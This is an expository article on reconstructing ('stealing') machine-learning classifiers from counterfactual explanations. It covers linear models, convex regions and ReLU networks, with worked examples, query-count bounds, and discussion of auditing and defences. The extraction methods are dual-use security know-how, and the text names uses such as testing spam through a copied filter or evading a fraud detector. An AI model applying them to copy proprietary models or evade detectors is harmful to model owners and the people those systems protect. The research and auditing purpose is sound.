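# Reconstructing a machine learning model from its counterfactual explanations

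## Counterfactual explanations and what it means to copy a model

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better outcome next time.

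The proposal also appealed to the companies that run the models. A counterfactual describes the outside facts on which a decision depended but leaves out the model's internal workings, which can involve millions of variables and which the company may regard as a trade secret. Wachter and colleagues stressed that each explanation conveys only minimal information. That is fair for a single explanation, but someone who collects a few hundred of them, for applicants of many kinds, may have enough to build a second model that makes nearly the same decisions. Researchers call this model reconstruction or model extraction. The deployed model is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate.

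### The decision boundary and the closest counterfactual

A classifier is a function f that assigns every input x to one of a fixed number of classes. For a loan model, x is a list of numbers called features, such as income, age and existing debt, and the classes are "approve" and "reject". Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a threshold, usually 0.5. The inputs at which the decision changes form the decision boundary. With two features, each applicant is a point on a plane and the boundary is a line or curve. With more features, the boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Anyone who knows the whole boundary and which class lies on each side can reproduce every decision the model makes.

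A counterfactual for x is an altered version c of the input that receives a different decision. Since a useful suggestion should ask for as little change as possible, the usual formulation, given for instance by Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, c) over all c, subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Here d(x, c) measures the distance between the two points. The solution is the closest counterfactual, and it lies at the decision boundary or just beyond it. If it lay any deeper, moving it slightly back along the straight line towards x would shorten the distance and keep the new decision, so it would not be the closest counterfactual.

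A counterfactual reveals more about the decision boundary than a label query does. A label query returns only the model's decision. This identifies the side of the boundary an input is on, but not its distance from the boundary. The closest counterfactual c to an input x lies at the boundary itself. Every input nearer to x than c must also receive the same decision as x, because otherwise the generator would have returned that input instead.

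Which point counts as closest depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the absolute change in each feature by a measure of how widely that feature varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features. Straight-line distance tends to spread small changes over many features, and it depends on the units. They tested this on a small neural network that predicts the first-year grades of law students. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, they searched for the closest point at which the predicted grade would fall to the average. Straight-line distance gave a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, the answer became 3.0 and 34. An attacker who does not know the distance measure therefore cannot be sure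 what region around x a counterfactual rules out.

### How services generate counterfactuals

A counterfactual generator is an algorithm that solves this problem exactly or approximately. Wachter and colleagues used gradient search, which moves a candidate point step by step in the direction that most quickly reduces a penalty. Their penalty was the distance to the original input plus a weight times the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output. They raised the weight until the output came close enough to the desired one. Such a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. This usually finds a counterfactual near the original input, but it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

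A single suggestion may also be useless to the person who receives it, for example if it calls for a new university degree. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) therefore introduces DiCE, a generator that returns several counterfactuals at once. DiCE also uses gradient search, but its penalty applies to the whole set and falls when the counterfactuals are close to the input and different from one another. These aims conflict, so two adjustable weights control the balance between them. The suggested changes can be large. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives two counterfactuals for a 33-year-old professional whose income a model predicts to be below $50,000. One adds a doctorate and capital gains of $33,703, and the other changes the occupation and adds capital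 gains of $99,985. Points like these may lie well past the boundary, inside the favourable region.

Gradient search does not work directly on tree ensembles, models that combine the outputs of many decision trees, because their output changes in jumps. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) instead writes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which branch the counterfactual takes at each level of each tree. A solver finds the closest counterfactual and proves that no closer one exists. The solver took a few seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on data with more than fifty features.

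Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, point to cases in which approximate methods overshot the smallest sufficient change, which an exact generator would find, by a factor of more than ten. Speed is also less of an obstacle to exact generation than it was. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a precomputed index, called a counterfactual map, that lets a service answer each request with an optimal counterfactual within milliseconds. Exact generators spare applicants needless effort, but they also give an attacker cleaner data, because each answer marks the decision boundary precisely.

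Most practical generators restrict the search. They may hold race or place of birth fixed, allow age only to rise, or exclude combinations of features that rarely occur. The result is the closest permitted point, and an unrestricted search might have found a closer one.

Services also differ in who gets an explanation. One-sided services give counterfactuals only for unfavourable decisions, so a rejected applicant learns what would have brought approval. Two-sided services give them for both kinds of decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for both, and Wang and colleagues note that a person with a good outcome might want to know which changes to avoid. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, expect one-sided services to be more common because few people ask why they were approved for a loan. It is also harder to copy a model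 from a one-sided service, since all the boundary points come from queries on the rejected side.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Researchers often call the attacker's access "black-box", meaning that the model's parameters are hidden. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object that this label covers very different situations. A service that returns only a decision and one that also returns a counterfactual both hide the model's parameters, but the second reveals much more per query. It is clearer to state separately what the attacker knows beforehand and what the service returns.

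An attacker can have prior knowledge of both the data and the model. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the input format and the number of classes and can gather some samples to submit, but knows nothing about the model's architecture or training. Aïvodji and colleagues vary these assumptions. In the case most favourable to the attacker, the attacker has records from the same population as the training data. In a weaker case, the attacker knows how common each value of each feature is, but not which values occur together. In the weakest, the attacker draws inputs at random and may submit records that could not describe a real person. The attacker may also know the model type, for instance that the target is a neural network with two hidden layers.

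The remaining constraint is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make. Many services charge per query and watch for unusual traffic, so an attack that needs a hundred queries is cheaper and harder to detect than one that needs a million.

The most obvious motive for copying a model is money. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied simple linear classifiers with 41 queries on average, using services that returned a precise confidence score with each decision. They calculated that such a copy would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time, after which the attacker could make unlimited predictions for free. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call this theft and distinguish it from reconnaissance, in which the attacker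 uses the copy to prepare another attack. For example, a spammer with a good copy of a spam filter can test messages offline until one gets through. A copy can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

Other motives are harmless or even useful. An auditor may want to examine a model without the owner's cooperation. Dissanayake and Dutta describe applicants who want to estimate their chances before they hand over their data, perhaps using explanations that earlier applicants have pooled. This could help people applying for credit cards, because each formal application can lower their credit score. The technique is the same in every case, and the term "attacker" is mostly used in the literature whatever the purpose.

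The subject grew out of work on services that return only predictions. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues set up their own models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial platforms and copied them with between 650 and 4,013 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations in the form of gradients, which show how sensitive a model's output is to each feature. They found that copying a model takes far fewer queries with gradients than with predictions. In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues published the first attack that uses counterfactuals. By August 2026, Oksuz and colleagues had counted 13 studies of model extraction through explanations.

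### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

A surrogate can succeed in several senses. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct answer, for instance whether the borrower in fact repaid. Fidelity is the share of inputs in a reference set on which the surrogate and the target give the same decision, right or wrong. For a target f, a surrogate s and a reference set R:

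fidelity of s = (number of inputs x in R with s(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs in R)

A surrogate can be more accurate than its target but have low fidelity, meaning that the two often disagree. Suppose a target with two classes is right on 85 of 100 cases and a surrogate on 90. If they make mistakes on entirely different cases, they disagree on 15 + 10 = 25 cases, and the fidelity is 75%. If the target also gets all the surrogate's mistaken cases wrong, they disagree on only 5 cases, and the fidelity is 95%. A thief who wants a working product might prefer the surrogate in either case because it is more accurate. An auditor or an applicant needs fidelity because they want to predict the target's decisions, including its mistakes.

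The most demanding standard is functional equivalence, which requires the surrogate and target to agree on every possible input. A functionally equivalent surrogate has 100% fidelity on any reference set, but it need not have the same parameters. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of neural network, doubling the parameters that feed into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so no set of queries could distinguish the two versions. Equivalence is also hard to confirm. Even with access to both networks' weights, deciding whether they agree everywhere is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is efficient in all cases. A perfect score on a finite test set is good evidence of equivalence, but not proof.

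Most studies of neural networks therefore report fidelity, but a fidelity figure means little without the target's rejection rate or separate figures for approved and rejected inputs. Suppose the target rejects 80% of the inputs in the reference set. A surrogate that rejects everyone then has 80% fidelity, even though it is wrong about every applicant the target approves. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the target half as often as that one does. If the target instead rejected half of the inputs, rejecting everyone would give 50% fidelity, and a surrogate with 90% fidelity would disagree with the target one fifth as often.

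A copy can fall short of 100% fidelity even when the attacker has the target's complete training data and training settings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy made under these conditions reached only 93.4%. Neural network training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data end with somewhat different decision boundaries.

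Fidelity also depends on where the reference inputs come from. Researchers use either realistic test data or inputs drawn uniformly, with every combination of feature values equally likely. Real applicants occupy a small part of the input space, while uniform draws cover all of it, including impossible cases such as a teenager with forty years of work experience. An attacker who trains a surrogate on realistic queries learns little about the boundary in regions without real applicants, which lowers fidelity on uniform inputs. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 98.17% agreement on test data and 94.32% on uniform inputs.

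Fidelity can also be higher on uniform inputs than on test data. Dissanayake and Dutta trained surrogates on 400 queries, treating the counterfactuals as ordinary training examples. On census income data, average fidelity was 91% on test data and 84% on uniform inputs. On credit-card default data, it was 89% on test data and 95% on uniform inputs. A likely reason for the credit-card result is that many real customers lie near that model's boundary, where a small error in the surrogate changes many decisions, while most of the input space lies far from it.

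Which agreement figure matters more depends on the purpose of the copy. An applicant who wants to know their odds needs a surrogate that agrees with the original model on realistic applicants, while an attacker trying to get an unusual input past a fraud detector needs one that also agrees where ordinary data are scarce.

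## Linear models: exact recovery from one or a few counterfactuals

Linear models are the easiest to copy. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For an input x with p features and a list of weights a, the total is

a·x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₚxₚ

and the model approves x if a·x is at least b. The decision boundary is the set of points at which a·x = b. With two features this is a straight line, with three a plane, and with more a flat surface called a hyperplane.

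Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, also has a flat boundary. It converts the total into a probability that always rises with the total, so approving everyone above a certain probability is the same as approving everyone above a certain total.

Multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number does not change a linear model's decisions. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and 4x₁ − 2x₂ = 6 describe the same line. The attacker therefore needs only the ratios between the weights and the position of the boundary. A surrogate that matches both is functionally equivalent to the target, though it may not reproduce a logistic regression's probabilities, which also depend on the overall size of the weights.

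### One counterfactual under straight-line distance

Suppose a service returns the closest counterfactual c to an input x under Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Every point inside the circle centered at x and passing through c receives the same decision as x, so the boundary touches the circle at c without entering it. This makes the boundary tangent to the circle, and therefore perpendicular to the line from x to c. The weight vector a is also perpendicular to the boundary, because a·z is the same for every point z on it. The change c − x is therefore a multiple of a.

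For example, a model that approves inputs when 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 3 will approve the query (3, 0), where the total is 6. A two-sided service then returns the counterfactual (1.8, 0.6), which lies on the boundary 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. The attacker subtracts the input from the counterfactual and uses the result, (−1.2, 0.6), as the weights. At the counterfactual, the weighted sum is −1.2 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = −1.8, so the boundary is −1.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ = −1.8. Dividing by −0.6 gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. The decision on (3, 0) shows which side the model approves.

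The number of counterfactuals needed does not depend on the number of features. For a model with 200 features, one counterfactual is a list of 200 numbers, which is enough to work out the proportions between all 200 weights.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) used this fact for auditing in *XAudit*. An auditor may want to know whether a lending model relies on an applicant's home postcode, which can stand in for race. The postcode feature has a nonzero weight exactly when it differs between x and c, so one counterfactual answers the question. Learning the weights from label queries takes more queries as the number of features grows. Dissanayake and Dutta later proved that the right angle also holds for smooth curved boundaries, at the counterfactual.

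### Distance measures with and without corners

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to other norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a change. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all features, and the L-infinity norm takes only the largest. The norms between these two raise each absolute change to a power q, add the results and take the q-th root. Euclidean distance is the case q = 2.

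Each norm has its own version of the circle, called a ball: the set of points within a given distance of x. In two dimensions the L1 ball is a diamond and the L-infinity ball is a square. Picture the ball growing around x until it touches the decision boundary. The point of contact is the closest counterfactual. If the ball is smooth there, only one flat surface can touch it at that point, and the attacker can calculate which one. The direction perpendicular to it is the gradient of the norm, the direction in which distance from x grows fastest. The recipe of Otto and colleagues is:

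estimated weights â = gradient of the norm at c − x

estimated threshold b̂ = â·c

One counterfactual therefore reveals the whole boundary under any norm that is differentiable away from zero, meaning its ball has no corners or edges. This covers every finite q greater than 1.

Under Euclidean distance the gradient points in the same direction as c − x, but this is not true of other norms. With q = 3, the query (3, 0) from the example has its counterfactual at about (1.892, 0.784), a change of (−1.108, 0.784). An attacker who assumed Euclidean distance would use these numbers as weights and get the wrong slope. To get the gradient's direction for q = 3, the attacker must square each number and keep its sign, which gives (−1.23, 0.61), in the correct ratio of −2 to 1.

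A norm whose ball has corners hides more. Under L1, the growing diamond usually meets the boundary at a corner, and many different lines can touch a corner without cutting into the diamond. The norm has no single gradient there. Instead it has a set of subgradients, one for each way in which a flat surface can touch the ball at that point. Formally, a subgradient of a norm at z is any vector g for which

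‖y‖ ≥ ‖z‖ + g·(y − z) for every y

The gradient is the only vector that meets this condition at a smooth point, but infinitely many vectors meet it at a corner, so there the attacker learns only that a is a multiple of one of them.

In the example, the query (3, 0) gives (1.5, 0) under L1, because lowering x₁ by 1.5 is enough to reach the boundary, whereas x₂ would have to rise by 3. The attacker learns that the boundary passes through (1.5, 0). The subgradients at the change (−1.5, 0) are all the vectors (−1, s) with s between −1 and 1, so the weight of x₂ is no larger in absolute value than that of x₁, but the exact slope is still unknown. A second query, (0, 1), gives (2, 1). Both counterfactuals lie on the boundary, so the boundary is the line through them, 2x₁ − x₂ = 3.

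With p features, p suitably spread points determine the hyperplane, just as three points determine a plane. Under L1, a linear model's counterfactuals change only the feature with the largest weight, unless several weights tie for largest. Two inputs that differ only in that feature therefore have the same counterfactual, and the second query is wasted. For example, (3, 0) and (5, 0) both lead to (1.5, 0). Otto and colleagues avoid this by using a first query to find the direction in which counterfactuals move. They then query p new inputs, one in that direction and the others in independent directions, for a total of p + 1 queries. If the first input lies exactly on the boundary, the service returns it unchanged and the attacker has to try another. This can raise the total to 2p − 1 queries in the worst case, but a randomly drawn input has zero probability of landing on the boundary.

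The example took only two queries, one fewer than p + 1, because the first counterfactual also served as a boundary point. The same reduction is possible with more features. Querying p randomly drawn inputs is almost surely enough, and the attacker then needs to know only that the counterfactuals lie on the boundary, not which distance measure was used. Knowing a smooth distance measure reduces the number of queries from p to one.

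Otto and colleagues recommend that owners who want to protect a linear model use norms with corners. The gain is small. For a credit model with 20 features, an attacker needs about 20 queries instead of one. The measure that Wachter and colleagues recommended, a rescaled L1 norm, is one of these.

Otto and colleagues work through the same boundary under L-infinity, where the closest counterfactual moves both features by equal amounts. The query (3, 0) gives (2, 1), and (−1, 1) gives (1, −1). The first counterfactual is enough to determine the signs of both weights. Lowering the weighted sum meant decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂, so the first weight is positive and the second negative. The two points give the equations 2a₁ + a₂ = b and a₁ − a₂ = b. Setting b = 1 gives the weights ⅓(2, −1). The paper prints ⅓(2, 1), which is a sign error.

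### Counterfactuals that lie past the boundary

A counterfactual exactly on the boundary is fragile. An applicant who follows the advice but earns slightly less than suggested will be rejected again. A robust counterfactual keeps its new decision under every perturbation up to a chosen size, called the robustness radius. For a linear model and Euclidean distance, the robust counterfactual lies past the boundary by exactly this radius.

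With a radius of 0.447, the query (3, 0) gives (1.4, 0.8) instead of (1.8, 0.6). The change, (−1.6, 0.8), has the same direction as before. An attacker who knows the radius can move 0.447 from the counterfactual back towards the input to reach (1.8, 0.6), then recover the boundary from that point and the direction of the change.

Otto and colleagues show that one robust counterfactual and one label query are enough to recover a linear model under a differentiable norm, and that p + 1 of each are enough under a norm with corners. The norm that defines the robustness radius does not affect these counts. Their equations use the label because the correction for the radius has opposite signs on the two sides of the boundary. They conclude that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy by doubling the number of queries. In practice they add little privacy, because a service that explains a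 decision will normally also state it, so a single request returns both the counterfactual and the label. In the Euclidean example, the attacker can locate the boundary without the label, since the boundary must lie between the input and the counterfactual.

These results assume that the attacker knows the radius. Without it, the attacker knows the direction of the boundary but not its exact position. Wang and colleagues solved this problem for two-sided services. They consider a generator that moves away from the input until the model's probability for the new class reaches some level, which the attacker may not know. The attacker submits the counterfactual c as a new query and receives the counterfactual of c, called c′. The two points are the same distance from the boundary, on opposite sides, so their midpoint, (c + c′)/2, is on the boundary, and their difference gives the direction of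 the weights. One input and these two counterfactuals produce a surrogate with 100% agreement.

The method works equally well on robust counterfactuals with an unknown radius. In the example, submitting (1.4, 0.8) returns (2.2, 0.4), and the midpoint between them is (1.8, 0.6).

The two distances must be equal, as they are when the model decides at a probability of 50% and the generator demands the same confidence in both directions. Suppose instead that a lender approves applicants only above 80%, and the generator stops at 90% on one side and 70% on the other. Because the probability follows an S-shaped curve, the midpoint would lie where the model's probability is about 82%, so the surrogate would have the right slope but a slightly misplaced boundary.

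The method fails on a one-sided service, because c is an approved input and gets no counterfactual. The attacker can still locate the boundary by querying labels at points on the segment between x and c, halving the remaining interval each time. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

### What unchosen answers reveal

Applicants who pool their explanations cannot choose the queries, so Otto and colleagues also worked out which other decisions can be inferred with certainty from any given set of explanations.

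Decisions without explanations already settle a good deal. If a linear model approves two inputs, it approves every point between them. Less obviously, a pair with different decisions also settles points outside the pair. Suppose the model approves (3, 0) and rejects (1, 0). A straight line can cross a flat boundary only once, so the model must also reject everything further along in the same direction, such as (0, 0) and (−10, 0). The general rule is that the model certainly rejects x if

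x = (u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + …) − (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

where the r's are rejected inputs, the s's are approved inputs, none of the coefficients u and w is negative, and the u's add up to exactly one more than the w's. For (0, 0), the coefficients are 1.5 for the rejected input and 0.5 for the approved one. A computer can check this condition quickly even for large collections.

A counterfactual adds a point on the decision boundary. It also adds a certified ball, which is centered on the input and extends as far as the counterfactual, and the decision cannot change inside it. Dissanayake and Dutta note that the certified ball does not depend on the model being linear.

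For a linear model, a counterfactual also determines decisions well outside the ball. For example, the L1 answer to the query (3, 0) was (1.5, 0), so the model makes the same decision throughout a diamond around (3, 0) that reaches 1.5 units along each axis. The boundary must pass through (1.5, 0) without entering this diamond, so it has to be at an angle of at least 45 degrees to the horizontal. The model therefore approves everything in the 90-degree wedge that opens to the right of (1.5, 0) and rejects everything in the wedge that opens to the left. Only the wedges above and below remain undecided. With more features, a single L1 answer settles a smaller share of the space. Under Euclidean distance, one answer fixes the boundary and so settles the whole space.

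Otto and colleagues give an efficient test that combines any mix of decisions and counterfactuals in this way. Someone with access to pooled explanations could use it to learn some decisions for certain without applying.

Dissanayake and Dutta consider a different kind of unchosen query. Their attacker draws inputs at random from the whole input space, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, and uses a one-sided service with Euclidean distance. A rejected input brings a counterfactual and therefore the whole model, while an approved input brings no counterfactual. If the model rejects a share v of the input space, the probability of having recovered it after n queries is

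1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If the model rejects half of the space, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding within five queries. If it rejects only 1%, the attacker needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance. On a two-sided service, the first query always succeeds.

The formula applies to an attacker who guesses blindly. An attacker who can choose inputs only has to invent an applicant with no income and large debts, whom the model will almost certainly reject. One-sidedness therefore gives a linear model very little protection, although it matters more for models that take many counterfactuals to reconstruct.

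### Limits, frozen features and whole numbers

The strongest results assume that the generator finds the exact closest counterfactual and that every feature can take any value. The first assumption is reasonable for linear models, but the second is much less realistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that the search for the closest counterfactual is a convex problem under a linear classifier, so any local optimum is also the global optimum.

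Simple limits on feature values can mislead an attacker. With the same boundary, the closest Euclidean counterfactual to (0, 0) is (1.2, −0.6). If x₂ is a debt and cannot be negative, the closest permitted counterfactual is (1.5, 0). Because only x₁ has changed, an attacker who trusts the right-angle rule will conclude that x₂ has no weight and that the boundary is x₁ = 1.5. This surrogate approves (2, 2), which the target rejects. The formula of Dissanayake and Dutta also overlooks this problem. They restrict counterfactuals to values between 0 and 1 but count every rejected query as a success, even when a limit has displaced its counterfactual. An attacker who notices that a feature is at its limit can still use (1.5, 0) as one boundary point and collect others.

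Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built a generator for linear models that respects such restrictions. It can also hold features fixed and restrict counts, such as the number of credit cards, to whole numbers.

The generator never changes a frozen feature, whatever its weight. If x₂ is frozen in the example, the query (3, 0) gives (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1). These are the same answers as under L1, and they reveal the boundary in the same way. With continuous features, Euclidean distance and no limits affecting the answer, the first answer gives the proportions between the weights of all the changeable features. Each frozen feature then requires one more query, in which the attacker submits a different value for it. Freezing features therefore does little to stop an attacker who can invent applicants, but it stops a person who can only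 submit their own record.

Holding features fixed causes more trouble for the single-query audit of Yadav and colleagues. Auditors are especially interested in features such as race and age, which a generator is likely to hold fixed. When it does, the fact that a feature didn't change is no evidence that its weight is zero.

Categorical and whole-number features are harder, because the counterfactual may not lie on the boundary. One hypothetical explanation in Ustun and colleagues' paper advises a rejected applicant to go from five credit cards to three. If this is the smallest change that works, four cards were not enough, so the boundary lies somewhere between three and four. The attacker gets only a range, whereas a continuous feature would have given an exact equation. Further answers narrow the possible weights but may never determine them. The attacker may still be able to copy the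 model's decisions perfectly, because a model with only discrete features and limited values has a finite number of possible inputs, and many sets of weights produce the same decisions on all of them. Otto and colleagues leave open how many queries this case takes.

The attacker may also not know the cost function. Ustun and colleagues propose cost functions based on percentiles, in which a raise counts for more if it moves the applicant past more of the population. The cost of a change then depends on where the applicant starts, and an attacker without the population data can apply neither the gradient recipe nor the certified ball. Counterfactuals on or very near the decision boundary still help determine the weights.

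Restrictions can also create a new kind of leak. For some applicants, no permitted change leads to approval, and the solver that Ustun and colleagues used could prove this in less than a tenth of a second. If the service reports this, the attacker learns that the model rejects every permitted alternative for that applicant, and those alternatives can cover a large part of the input space.

### Linear models in regulated lending

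Linear models are still common in lending, where rejected applicants are likely to want explanations. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes logistic regression and closely related models as still dominant for estimating the probability that a borrower will default.

Otto and colleagues attribute the popularity of linear models in banking partly to regulation, citing 2011 guidance from the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve replaced this in 2026 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. According to the new guidance, a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, and interpretability measures are one way to check whether a model is sound. This gives banks a reason to prefer simple models, but the guidance is not binding.

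*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* reports that 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring in November 2024. The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 and found that 10 of them did so. These figures do not show how many lenders have given up linear models. The ECB notes that it is not yet clear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act.

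## Curved boundaries and neural networks: how many queries the theory requires

If a curved boundary is smooth at the counterfactual, the right-angle rule for linear models still holds and gives the attacker the plane tangent to the boundary at that point. This plane matches the boundary accurately only near the counterfactual, so the attacker needs many planes, each from a different counterfactual.

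### Enclosing a convex region

The easiest curved case is a convex approved region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every tangent plane then has the entire approved region on one side. The attacker's surrogate approves only inputs that lie on that side of every tangent plane. These inputs form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, which encloses the approved region. The surrogate therefore approves every input the target approves, and its only mistakes are approving inputs in the gaps between the true boundary and the polytope.

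Suppose the input space is a square with sides of length 1, and the target approves inputs inside a central disc of radius 0.4. Four evenly spaced tangent lines form a square around the disc. A surrogate that approves everything inside this smaller square disagrees with the target on 13.7% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Using eight lines reduces the disagreement to 2.8%, and using 16 reduces it to 0.7%.

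Dissanayake and Dutta proved a general rate for n random queries and d features. The approved region must be convex and its boundary must curve smoothly. As n grows, the expected error, meaning the share of uniform inputs on which surrogate and target disagree, shrinks in the order of

n^(−2/(d−1))

The proof uses a 2004 theorem by Böröczky and Reitzner on the volume between a convex body and a polytope made from random tangent planes. The input space has volume 1, so this volume equals the expected error.

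The exponent follows from the geometry of the boundary. The gap between a smooth surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from where they touch. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so n points spread over it are roughly n^(−1/(d−1)) apart, and squaring this distance gives the rate, n^(−2/(d−1)).

To halve the error, the attacker must multiply the number of queries by 2^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of features. This factor is 2 for three features, 32 for 11 and 1,024 for 21. An attacker who has made 500 queries to a model with 21 features would need about 512,000 to halve the error.

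Choosing the queries more cleverly would probably not improve the exponent. *Best and random approximation of a convex body by a polytope* (Prochno, Schütt and Werner, 2021) reviews results on polytopes inside a convex body. Even with the best placement of N corners, the error shrinks on the order of N^(−2/(d−1)), and random placement is almost as good. These results concern corners rather than tangent planes, but the exponent comes from the same geometry in both cases.

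Dissanayake and Dutta tested their theorem on a spherical boundary, since spheres are known to be hard to approximate with polytopes. The sphere had radius 1 and was centred on one corner of the input space. For several numbers of features, the error fell faster than predicted, perhaps because the predicted rate describes very large numbers of queries. In the disc example, the error fell faster at first. Going from four to eight lines cut it to a fifth, and each later doubling cut it to about a quarter.

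When there are many features, error on uniformly sampled inputs is a weak measure of how well a surrogate reproduces this sphere. With ten features, the ball fills only 0.25% of the input space, so a surrogate that rejected everyone would have a fidelity above 99.7%.

The rate is also slow because the surrogate is built from flat faces. An attacker who knew that the boundary was a sphere would need only two counterfactuals. The line from each query through its counterfactual passes through the centre, so two such lines locate the centre, and the radius is the distance from the centre to either counterfactual.

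Dissanayake and Dutta also compared the predicted rate with results on real data. The theorem predicts that doubling the queries cuts the error by about 10% for census income data with 14 features and by about 14% for home-equity credit data with ten. The measured error fell faster on both datasets. This shows that trained surrogates can beat the predicted rate, but it does not test the theorem, because the surrogates were neural networks instead of polytopes and the targets' approved regions were not necessarily convex.

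### Regions that curve the other way

If the rejected region is convex instead, the closest counterfactuals still give tangent planes, and the attacker can use them to enclose it. But Dissanayake and Dutta note that the queries must be much closer together to produce evenly spaced planes.

A disc shows why. If the disc is the approved region, two rejected inputs at twice its radius from the centre have counterfactuals half as far apart as the inputs. If the disc is the rejected region, two inputs at a tenth of its radius from the centre have counterfactuals ten times as far apart as the inputs, so a small gap between queries can leave a long stretch of boundary unexplored.

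Sharp bends are even harder to reconstruct. Suppose the rejected region is an ellipse 2 units long and 0.4 units wide. Along its long axis, only inputs within 0.04 units of a tip have that tip as their closest counterfactual, so random queries will rarely reveal the tip.

Many boundaries curve one way in some places and the other way elsewhere. Neither side of the boundary is then an intersection of half-spaces, and Dissanayake and Dutta give no comparable formula for this case.

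### Neural networks with flat pieces

The decision boundary of a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so the problem of curvature does not arise. Each unit in the network calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. As long as the same units are active, the network's score is a linear function of the input, which makes that piece of the boundary flat. When a unit switches on or off, a different linear function takes over, and the two functions agree where they meet, which is why the pieces join. As with logistic regression, converting the score into a probability does not change the boundary's shape.

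One counterfactual inside a flat piece of the boundary determines that piece's plane. To count the queries needed, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into a grid of cubic cells, small enough that the boundary is flat within nearly every cell it crosses. Let k be the number of cells the boundary crosses. Each of these cells has a set of inputs whose closest counterfactual lies in it, and v is the volume of the smallest such set.

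A uniform random query has a probability of at least v of producing a counterfactual in any given boundary cell. The probability that n queries all miss that cell is at most (1 − v)ⁿ. There are k cells, so the probability of missing at least one is at most k times as large. This gives

probability of success ≥ 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

where success means at least one counterfactual in every boundary cell. With k = 100 and v = 0.01, the formula guarantees a probability of about 0.34 after 500 queries and 0.996 after 1,000. Below about 460 queries the result is negative, so there is no guarantee at all.

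This example is the best case for 100 cells. The regions for different cells cannot overlap, and their volumes add up to at most 1, so v is at most 1/k. If a one-sided service rejects half of the input space, v is at most 0.005 for 100 cells, and the guarantee after 1,000 queries is only about 0.33.

The grid formula can greatly overstate the number of queries needed. With ten features and cells of side 0.1, a flat boundary straight across the input space passes through a billion cells, but one counterfactual determines the whole boundary.

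Corners and edges cause a different difficulty, because the line from a query to a counterfactual on one of them does not reveal the direction of any single flat piece of the boundary. For example, a model might have ten features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and approve an input only if every feature is at least 0.5. A ReLU network can represent this rule exactly, and its boundary has ten flat pieces. A query's counterfactual lies inside a particular piece only if the query fails on the corresponding feature alone, which is true of only one input in 1,024. Inputs that fail on more than one feature have counterfactuals on an edge or corner.

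If we apply the formula to the ten pieces instead of to grid cells, a 95% guarantee takes about 5,400 random queries. An attacker who already knew the form of the rule could find all ten thresholds with one query, an input of all zeros, because the closest counterfactual would have 0.5 for every feature.

The formula does not show how to assemble the surrogate, even when the attacker has a counterfactual in every cell. The attacker does not know how fine the grid must be or where one flat piece ends and the next begins.

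### A surrogate that agrees at the counterfactuals

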